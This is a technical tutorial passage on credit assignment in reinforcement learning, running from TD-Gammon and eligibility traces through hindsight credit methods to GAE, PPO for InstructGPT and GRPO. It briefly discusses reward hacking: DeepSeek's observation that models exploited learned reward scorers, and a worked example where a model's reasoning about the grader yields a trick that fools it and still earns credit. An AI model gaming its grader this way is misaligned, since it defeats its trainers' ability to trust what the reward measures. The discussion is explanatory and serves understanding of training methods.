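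Tesauro set $\lambda$ to 0.7, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. If a lucky roll raised White's estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, the correction for the position just before the roll would be proportional to 0.2. The corrections for the three positions before that would be proportional to 0.14, 0.098 and 0.069, and the correction for the position ten moves earlier to about 0.006. None of those positions caused the roll, but bad rolls followed similar positions in other games, so the corrections for luck cancelled over many games, much as they do for a useless token.

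#### How well it played

The first networks' only input was the number of pieces at each location. The best of them, trained on 200,000 games, won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program. The same type of network trained on more than 15,000 positions labelled with a human expert's moves won 59.4%. In a direct match of 10,000 games, the self-taught network beat the expert-trained one 55% to 45%. It also played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad using hand-designed features.

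Adding those features produced the versions that played leading humans. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives the results.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | lost 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | lost 7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | lost 1 point |

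Robertie, a former world champion, judged TD-Gammon 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. The matches were too short to measure such a small gap, because dice decide many games. Longer training and, from version 2.0, a search that looked two moves ahead also contributed to the improvement between versions.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts opened the game. They had long preferred a risky move called slotting for some opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis favored splitting the two rearmost pieces, and within a few years slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

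#### How credit reached the opening

A trace with $\lambda = 0.7$ has a half-life of about two moves. In a game of 55 moves, the final error reaches the opening position with a weight of $0.7^{54}$, or about 4 in a billion. A single result therefore had almost no direct effect on what the network learned about openings.

The network learned to evaluate positions near the end from results, and positions in the middle from its own estimates of those near the end. Over hundreds of thousands of games, it learned to evaluate opening positions from its estimates of the middle. It could also generalize from one position to similar ones. Tesauro found, against intuition, that the full-game network played the early part well and the final race rather poorly. He concluded that the network's design and how it represented the board mattered more than distance from the result.

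On simple endgames, the choice of $\lambda$ had almost no effect on the best performance, though larger values sped up learning. In the full game, values below 0.7 did about as well as 0.7, and values above it seemed to do worse. After 1992, Tesauro trained with $\lambda = 0$, which halved the computation.

TD-Gammon could also choose good moves with inaccurate estimates. The network was typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move is often better than the next by 1 point or less. But the program compared positions that differed by a single move, and the network's estimates for them were all off by about the same amount. The board also shows everything that matters for the rest of the game, so Sutton's failure case could not occur.

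### A key, some apples and a door

In many tasks, an early choice matters only much later, and unrelated rewards arrive in between. Researchers often test credit rules on key-to-door tasks, in which an agent can pick up a key at the start and needs it to open a door at the end. Here is a version with round numbers.

At step 1, the agent takes the key half the time. It then spends 100 steps in a room of apples, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At step 102, the door gives a reward of 2 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected return is 52 with the key and 50 without it, so taking the key has an advantage of +1. Every later action has an advantage of zero.

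A learner that uses the full return minus a baseline of 51 gives the key the right credit on average, but the apples add noise with a standard deviation of 5. In 38% of games where the agent takes the key, bad luck with the apples makes the credit negative, so training discourages the right choice. The difference between the two choices reaches two standard errors only after around 100 games.

A trace with $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces the noise. Applied to actions, this weighting of TD errors is generalized advantage estimation, which many language model trainers use. Suppose the critic has learned the average value of the apples but not that the key matters. It predicts a reward of 1 from the door, so a door that gives a reward of 2 produces a TD error of +1. Picking up the key, 101 steps before the door, receives only $0.95^{101} \approx 0.0056$ of credit, while the last move in the apple room,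 which did not affect the reward, receives 0.95.

| Credit rule | What the critic knows | Average credit for taking the key | Noise from the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | nothing about the key | +1 | 5 |
| λ = 0.95 | nothing about the key | +0.0056 | 1.5 |
| λ = 0 | nothing about the key | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.95 | the key's true worth | +1 | 1.5 |
| λ = 0 | the key's true worth | +1 | 0 |

Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95 cuts the noise by a factor of about 3 and the key's credit by a factor of about 180. Once the critic has learned the key's value, lowering $\lambda$ no longer reduces the key's credit, because the critic's estimate rises by 1 when the agent picks up the key and the credit doesn't need a trace to carry it back.

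But the critic has to learn this from the same errors. With $\lambda = 0$ and a separate value for each state, information about the reward moves back one step per game, so the agent must take the key about 100 times before its first choice receives any credit. If the state description doesn't record whether the agent has the key, the critic can never learn this, which is Sutton's failure case.

### Crediting a step by what it changed

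Three methods try to connect a reward to an early action directly, without passing the credit through every step in between.

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues released in 2018, trains a model to predict the final return from the sequence so far, then redistributes the reward according to how much each step changes the prediction. With a perfect predictor in the key task, the prediction rises from 51 to 52 when the agent takes the key, moves up or down by 0.5 with each apple step, and doesn't change at the door, so the key gets its credit at step 1. The hard part is now training the predictor, which has to detect an effect of 2 among 100 noisy rewards.

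Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed Hindsight Credit Assignment (HCA) in 2019. The method trains a model to estimate, given a state and a later event, how likely the agent was to have taken each action in that state. If this estimate is higher than the probability the policy gave the action, the action probably helped bring about the event.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, write the version based on rewards as

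$$Q(s_t, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s_t, r_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s_t$, given the reward that arrived $k$ steps later. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a reward given an action to the probability of the action given the reward.

In the key task, the door gives a reward of 2 only if the agent took the key, so after that reward the hindsight probability of having taken it is 1. The policy's probability was 0.5, so the ratio is 2. The door gives this reward in half of all games, so it contributes 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 to the estimate for taking the key and nothing to the estimate for walking past. Getting an apple doesn't depend on whether the agent took the key, so an apple's ratio is 1 for both actions. The update sums over all the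 actions the agent could have taken, so an apple's contributions add up to zero by the same algebra as a baseline's. The apples therefore add no noise to the key's credit in any game.

The original HCA computes credit from future states instead of rewards, which can undo the benefit. If the state shows the key in the agent's hand, every state in the apple room shows that the agent took it. The ratio is then as large for an apple as for the door, so taking the key gets credit for the apples as well. Meulemans and colleagues showed in 2023 that this version can degenerate into REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that credits each action with all later rewards. Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), computes credit from rewards.

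### Removing the noise from immediate rewards

COCOA applies hindsight only to later rewards. The reward at the same step as the action still goes to that action in full, as in REINFORCE. Ramesh and colleagues show that this can make the method perform poorly when immediate rewards are noisy. Their fix, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward as well.

They first compared R-HCA and COCOA on a single choice between two actions, with average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. When the policy chooses each action half the time, the exact gradient is 0.25. Over 1,000 samples and with a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA's estimates averaged 0.24 with a variance of 0.11, while COCOA's averaged 0.20 with a variance of 5.99.

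The longer test is a version of the umbrella problem, in which an agent decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella and finds out much later whether it was right. Each episode has 50 steps. Only the first action affects the reward, and it should match a context the agent can see. The last step gives a reward of +0.02 for a match and −0.02 for a mismatch. Every other step gives −0.08 or +0.12 at random.

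The first choice therefore changes the return by 0.04, while the random rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7. It would take about 4,900 episodes, or 245,000 steps, to tell the two choices apart by total return at two standard errors. A trace with $\lambda = 0.8$ would pass less than 0.002% of the last TD error back to the first action.

Ramesh and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps, in ten runs, and learned the hindsight models alongside the policy. R-HCA learned the right first action fastest, followed by COCOA. Both beat standard actor-critic methods with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.8 and 1. HCA based on future states did no better than the actor-critic methods, as expected from the 2023 analysis.

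Which method does better depends on the task. In a second environment, a fruit falls for 39 steps and the agent moves a paddle to catch it, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. A catch gives a reward of +1 and a miss −1, and the steps before the end give random rewards. With random rewards of ±1.5 and a freeze after 4 steps, the actor-critic method with $\lambda = 0.8$ failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. With random rewards of ±0.5, the actor-critic method performed best at nearly every freezing time.

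One of these easier settings froze the paddle after 20 steps. The trace then passed only about 1.4% of the final error back to the last useful move, yet the actor-critic method still beat R-HCA. The critic had probably learned which paddle positions lead to a catch, as TD-Gammon's network learned which openings lead to wins.

The hindsight methods did worst on Lunar Lander, where they all ended far behind the actor-critic method. In this standard simulation, an agent lands a spacecraft and gets frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that a reward with several parts gives the hindsight model too little information to identify the responsible action. The model also has to keep relearning, because the probability that a past action led to a reward changes whenever the policy does.

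The proof that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's assumes a perfect hindsight model and covers only single choices and tasks with one reward at the end. In other tasks, R-HCA can have higher variance than COCOA.

### A trace of 0.95 on the 1,000-token response

The 1,000-token response has two nonzero TD errors, +0.4 at the key insight and +0.1 at the last token. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the trace halves an error for about every 13.5 tokens it carries the error back.

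| Token | What the model writes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | remark on grading | 0.0000002 |
| 300 | working | 0.0024 |
| 350 | working | 0.031 |
| 390 | working | 0.24 |
| 399 | working | 0.38 |
| 400 | key insight | 0.40 |
| 401 | rest of the solution | almost 0 |
| 990 | rest of the solution | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | last token | 0.10 |

Token 120 gets almost no credit because it comes 280 tokens before the insight, and $0.95^{280}$ is about 0.0000006. The last token's error has a weight of about $10^{-20}$ at token 120. This happens to be right for the remark on grading, but an essential step at token 120 would also get almost no credit unless the critic raised its estimate when the model wrote that step.

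The tokens just before the insight receive much more credit. The insight's TD error produces about 8 units of credit across the whole response, of which the insight itself receives 0.4. The 20 tokens from 381 to 400 receive 64% of the total. If the model had made its 50-token remark on grading at tokens 350 to 399, the remark would have received about 7 units without helping at all.

With an accurate critic, that credit is noise that averages to zero. When the model misses the insight, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the same remark receives an equal amount of negative credit. A full return with $\lambda = 1$ would spread that noise over every earlier token, while $\lambda = 0.95$ keeps most of it within the last few dozen. Some recent methods apply traces to language models without training a critic.

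Hindsight credit would distinguish the insight from the remark wherever the remark appeared. The insight appears in 90% of correct responses (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9), compared with 50% of all responses. A correct answer therefore raises the insight's score by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while a wrong answer earns a reward of 0 and leaves the score unchanged. Half of responses are correct, so the average push is 0.2, the same as the exact policy gradient. A word in the remark is as common in correct responses as in all responses, so it gets no push.

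This needs a model that knows how much more often each token appears in correct responses than in all responses. For a terminal reward of 1 or 0, Bayes' rule turns that ratio into

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{correct})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

which is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for the insight and 1 for the remark. A critic that could estimate the chance of success before and after each token would supply the same two numbers. The fixes in R-HCA would add little here, because COCOA and R-HCA compute identical updates at every step whose immediate reward is zero, and in this response that is every token except the last.

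## Generalized advantage estimation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) applies the decaying weights of an eligibility trace to actions, and early systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relied on it. In RLHF, a language model learns from the scores of a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which they prefer. The reward model gives one score to a whole response, and a critic must estimate which of several hundred tokens contributed to it.

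### Deriving the estimator

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues developed GAE to teach simulated robots to walk. They credited the formula to papers from 1998 and 2009 and added the analysis that made it usable with large neural networks.

The derivation starts from the TD error $\delta_t$, which is already an estimate of an action's advantage. If the critic's values are exact, the average of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ after an action is that action's $Q$, and subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves the advantage. Adding the next few TD errors gives an estimate that looks $k$ steps ahead:

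$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1} = G_t^{(k)} - V(s_t)$$

The intermediate values cancel, as they do in the sum of TD errors over a whole response, leaving the $k$-step return $G_t^{(k)}$ minus the baseline.

GAE averages these estimates with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = (1-\lambda) \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat{A}_t^{(k)}$$

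The TD error $l$ steps ahead appears, multiplied by $\gamma^l$, in every estimate that looks at least $l+1$ steps ahead. The weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. The average is therefore

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This is the same fading sum that TD(λ) uses to correct a value. GAE uses it to weight the update of the policy.

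### Bias at one end, noise at the other

At the two ends of the scale, the sum reduces to

$$\lambda = 0: \quad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\lambda = 1: \quad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots - V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate relies on the critic to predict all rewards after the next one, whereas with $\lambda = 1$ it uses the observed rewards and the critic supplies only the baseline.

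An error in $V(s_t)$ affects only the noise, as with any baseline. An error in $V(s_{t+1})$ can also bias the policy gradient, because the next state depends on the action. If the critic overrates the text that follows a certain word, the $\lambda = 0$ estimate gives that word too much credit every time it is sampled. The $\lambda = 1$ estimate doesn't contain $V(s_{t+1})$, so critic errors don't bias the gradient, but the estimate includes the randomness of every later step. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the greater danger, since a biased method can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

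"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" notes that a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the update even if the critic is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong. This may be why the best $\lambda$ in the paper's experiments was lower than the best $\gamma$. For a simulated two-legged robot, the best results came with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Learning to stand up from the floor went about equally well with $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and poor performance. These robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, so their critics had far more to learn from than the critic of a language model that gets one reward per response.

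How much bias is tolerable depends on how many rollouts each update averages over. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compare the direction of an estimated update with the direction of the true policy gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine of the angle between them is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine for the estimator's average update, which is 1 if the estimator is unbiased, and $\nu$ measures its noise. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the result above $c$.

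Suppose an estimator that relies heavily on its critic has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, and an unbiased one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 rollouts, the biased estimator does better, at 0.42 against 0.30. The two are equal at about 400 rollouts, and with 4,000 the unbiased estimator does better, at 0.89 against 0.59.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on simulated robots, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. The formula's median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah, a running robot. The estimators that relied most on the critic lost more alignment with the true gradient during training.

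### What PPO does with the advantages

PPO, the method that also trained OpenAI Five, works in rounds. The current model writes a batch of responses, and the critic estimates the value before every token. The trainer then computes the TD errors and works backwards from the last token, using

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

so a single pass gives every token its own advantage. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase

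$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

At the start of a round $\rho_t = 1$, and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. The advantages determine the direction of the update, and clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. For example, suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the model wrote a token with probability 0.30. That token's term in the objective stops raising the probability at 0.36 if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it at 0.24 if the advantage is negative.

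The critic learns from the same batch, usually by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the returns that followed. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before this update, because if the critic first fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of this method. The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow users' instructions, and called the results InstructGPT. Hired labelers first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. The researchers then used PPO to train the model on about 31,000 prompts from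 OpenAI's customers, with the reward model's score as the reward.

The paper's appendix on this last stage gives most of the settings that matter for credit.

| Setting | InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 1 (no discount in the advantage estimate) |
| λ | not given |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 |
| Longest response | 1,000 tokens |
| Critic | 6 billion parameters, starting as a copy of the reward model |
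| Training | 256,000 responses in batches of 512 |

All three policy sizes used the same critic design, so the largest policy had a critic with about a thirtieth as many parameters as the policy itself. Ouyang and colleagues had tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for a critic. PPO would also have needed much more compute with such a large critic.

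A critic copied from the reward model starts with some information about what labelers like, but the reward model was trained to score finished answers. The critic has to predict the final score from an unfinished answer, and that score depends on what the current policy writes next. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, describe this as a mismatch at the start of training between a capable pretrained policy and a critic that still has to catch up.

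InstructGPT's reward also included a penalty for drifting away from its starting model, equal to 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the response. That logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the trainer can subtract each token's share at its own position. A token that has become twice as likely as it was in the starting model lowers the reward at its position by 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. The reward model's score still comes only at the end.

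#### How the score reaches an early token

With a terminal reward $R$, no discount and no penalty, the advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \left(V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\right) + \lambda^{T-t}\left(R - V(s_T)\right)$$

If $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate reduces to $R - V(s_t)$, and the score reaches every token in full. If $\lambda = 0.95$, the last term has almost no effect on early tokens. At token 100 of an 800-token response, its weight is $0.95^{700}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. That token receives credit only if the critic's estimate changes at that token or within the next few dozen.

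Suppose a user asks for a short story and the model opens with a list of facts. In the first such responses, the low score affects only the last tokens. But the critic learns to predict the low score from every prefix, including the one ending with the list's first line. In later responses, its estimate drops as soon as a list begins, so the opening tokens get a negative advantage even though the score arrives hundreds of tokens later.

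With $\lambda = 0$, TD-Gammon had to pass information back one position at a time over many games. A critic trained on the full return can skip this because every prefix of a response has the final score as its target. But it must recognize a bad opening in a response it has never seen. Each InstructGPT prompt came up only about eight times in training, so the critic had to generalize from similar prompts and responses.

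InstructGPT's reward also differed from the 0 or 1 that an answer checker gives. The reward model scored the whole response, so an idle remark could change the score directly if labelers disliked such remarks. With a checker that looks only at the final answer, the credit rule has to separate useful reasoning from idle text.

### The 1,000-token response at three settings of λ

In the example, the critic's estimate is 0.5 until the insight at token 400 and 0.9 afterwards. The table shows the credit four tokens receive when the answer is correct, with $\gamma = 1$.

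| Token | What the model writes | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | remark on grading | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.5 |
| 400 | key insight | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 401 | rest of the solution | 0 | almost 0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | last token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, every token up to and including the insight gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and every later token gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The advantages of the remark's 50 tokens add up to 25, compared with 0.5 for the insight. After this success, training raises the probability of each token in the remark as much as it raises the insight's.

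With $\lambda = 1$, separating the remark from the insight requires averaging over many rollouts. The remark gets +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so its credit averages zero. The insight precedes a right answer nine times out of ten, so its credit averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is its true advantage. Because this critic is accurate, $\lambda = 0.95$ separates the two within a single rollout. The insight gets 0.4 and the remark gets almost nothing, whether the answer turns out right or wrong.

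A critic can also misjudge the remark, as in the earlier case where its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at token 150 and stays there until token 400. This could happen if the model had commented on grading mostly in easy problems, which it usually solves. The critic's estimate would then be too high when the model made the same comment in a harder problem.

| λ | Average credit for token 150 |
|---|---|
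| 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.95 | +0.1 |
| 0.9993 | +0.015 |
| 1 | 0 |

These are averages over right and wrong answers, so more rollouts don't remove them. If the critic corrects itself $k$ tokens after its mistake, the token's average credit is $0.1 \times (1 - \lambda^k)$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the credit also spreads back over the rest of the remark, which receives about 1.8 units in an average rollout even though it didn't help.

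The critic's mistake may not last. As the model starts commenting on grading in hard problems too, the comment stops predicting success, and training on the returns lowers the critic's estimate again. The remark then has an advantage of zero. But zero advantage doesn't make the remark less likely, and with $\gamma = 1$ the extra tokens don't reduce the return, so a remark that spread because of a temporary error can remain.

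Even a perfect critic only estimates how text affects the reward. If thinking about the grader led the model to a trick that fooled the grader, the critic's estimate would correctly rise during that passage, and GAE would credit the passage as it would any other insight.

### λ in recent language model training

Because $\gamma$ is usually set to 1, $\lambda$ alone controls the balance between bias and noise, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 is harder to justify for longer responses. For the first token of a 23,000-token response, the actual outcome would have a weight of about $10^{-512}$, so the credit would depend entirely on the critic.

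VAPO, a 2025 method for training with a critic on long reasoning, ties $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

The outcome then has a weight of at least about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, however long the response is. Wei and colleagues tested $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.5 and 1.5. In the 1,000-token example with an accurate critic, these settings give the following credit after a correct answer.

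| Setting | λ | Outcome's weight at the first token | Credit for the remark (token 120) | Credit for the insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the remark gets more than four fifths of the insight's credit in this rollout. Such settings protect training from the critic's errors, but the critic loses most of its ability to single out the useful token, so training again depends on averaging over many rollouts.

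Trainers often use a separate $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and usually set it to 1, so the critic learns from real outcomes even when the policy's credit relies on the critic. Wei and colleagues do this, and also train the critic for a while before the policy starts learning. Their critic receives information that the policy doesn't, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem. This adds no bias as long as, given the text so far, the hidden information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose.

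They compared PPO at these settings with GRPO, which has no critic and gives every token in a response the same advantage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in a computer terminal. On mathematics, the best PPO setting led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO setting with 1,024 or more. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048, though each terminal result comes from a single training run.

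The settings that relied most on the critic were the first to lose their lead. In the robot tasks, where Wei and colleagues also tried $\lambda = 1$, the score stayed within 0.004 of the score at $\alpha = 1.5$, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that end of the range, the critic helped mainly by providing a better baseline.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses $\lambda = 1$ for its standard PPO runs. With that setting, the difference in credit between neighboring tokens is the change in the critic's estimate, $\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so the critic's estimates still determine how tokens rank within a response. The paper also tests VAPO, which combines the length-dependent $\lambda$ with other changes. On a set of mathematics tests, VAPO scored 32.0% against PPO's 34.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 37.6% against 37.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model. The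 length-dependent $\lambda$ brought no clear gain in these runs.

Wang and colleagues think the critic itself is the weak point, because a standard critic predicted whether the value rose or fell between two points in a response about as well as a coin toss. Their own critic, TPPO, builds its estimate from changes. For a reward of 1 or 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{logit}\, V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\, V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{correct})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}$$

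where $\text{logit}\, V = \log \frac{V}{1-V}$ is the logarithm of the odds of success. In the example, the insight appears in 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of success by 9, from even to 9 to 1. A word of the remark is equally common in both and leaves the odds alone. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It learns only from whether the final answer was right.

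With this critic, average accuracy on the mathematics tests was 7.0 points higher than with PPO for the smaller model and 8.4 points higher for the larger. TPPO also beat PPO when Wang and colleagues set the policy's $\lambda$ to 0.95, and when they set it to 0 and applied the rule to whole segments of text instead of single tokens. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters.

Most current training does not require choosing $\lambda$. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, methods without a critic dominate, and nearly all methods assign credit from the full outcome.

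## GRPO and DeepSeek-R1: one advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a language model without a critic. The trainer samples several responses to the same prompt, compares their rewards, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the 1,000-token example, the remark on grading therefore gets as much credit as the key insight. Averaged over many rollouts, the update still makes the insight more likely and leaves the remark's probability unchanged. Several papers treat the equal credit as a flaw, but the distortions in GRPO come from other parts of the formula.

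### From a group of rewards to an advantage

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid training PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. A critic is also hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that in long reasoning, the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished response.

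For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The mean estimates the value of the prompt, which is the critic's job in PPO. Every token in response $i$ then receives $\hat{A}_i$, and the trainer adjusts the policy to increase

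$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{U_1}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{U_G}{|o_G|}\right)$$

$|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $U_i$ is the sum of PPO's clipped terms over those tokens, all of which use the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

DeepSeek's researchers first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, sampling 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. The trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. They also explored a version in which a learned model scores every reasoning step, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. They used no learned scorers for the reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1, because in large training runs they had seen models exploit such scorers to obtain reward in ways the designers did not intend (reward hacking).

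### Four responses, two of them correct

Suppose the trainer samples four responses to the example prompt and two are correct, including the 1,000-token one. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each token in a correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each token in a wrong one gets −1. This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±0.87.

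| Token | What the model writes | PPO, λ = 0.95 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | remark on grading | 0.0000002 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 400 | key insight | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 401 | rest of the solution | almost 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | last token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The PPO columns assume an accurate critic. Without the division, GRPO would give every token an advantage of 0.5, which is what PPO with $\lambda = 1$ gives the tokens up to the insight. After the insight, PPO's critic has raised its estimate to 0.9, while GRPO still compares the reward with 0.5.

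Tokens with the same advantage can change the model by different amounts. If the trainer could adjust each token's score directly, the push on a sampled token would be its advantage times one minus its probability. With an advantage of 1, a token that the model wrote with probability 0.2 gets a push of 0.8, and one it wrote with probability 0.99 gets 0.01. Most words in a stock phrase are nearly certain once the phrase has begun, so the update falls mainly on the few tokens where the model could plausibly have written something else, which for the remark is mostly where it starts.

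### Why the average update is right

The argument is simplest if every token's credit is the bare reward $R$, with no baseline and no division. The probability of a response $o$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

$$\log P_\theta(o) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_o P_\theta(o) R(o)$. Because $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$,

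$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_o P_\theta(o)\, R(o)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The right-hand side is the update that credits every token with $R$. Its average over everything the model might write exactly equals the gradient of the expected reward.

The same average separates useful tokens from useless ones. Consider all the rollouts that reach the same text $s$. Those that continue with token $a$ earn $Q(s,a)$ on average, so the average update at $s$ is

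$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The two sides differ by $V(s)$ times a sum that is zero, as with any baseline. If the scores could be adjusted directly, the average push on the score of token $a$ would be $\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$. For the insight, which the model writes half the time, this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For every token of the remark it is zero, because the chance of success is the same whichever word the model writes there. A token that lowers the chance of success gets a negative push.

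Subtracting a baseline does not change this result as long as the baseline is fixed before the model chooses the token. The value of the prompt meets that condition for every token in the response.

#### A poor estimate that does no harm on average

After the insight, the answer is right nine times out of ten. With a baseline of 0.5, each later token therefore gets an advantage of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4 on average, although its true advantage is zero. After a missed insight, the chance of success is 0.1, and each later token gets −0.4 on average.

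These errors cancel because they are the same for every word the model could have written at that point. The probabilities must sum to 1, so pushing all of them up at once changes none of them. The pushes on "therefore" and "so" in the first section cancelled in the same way.

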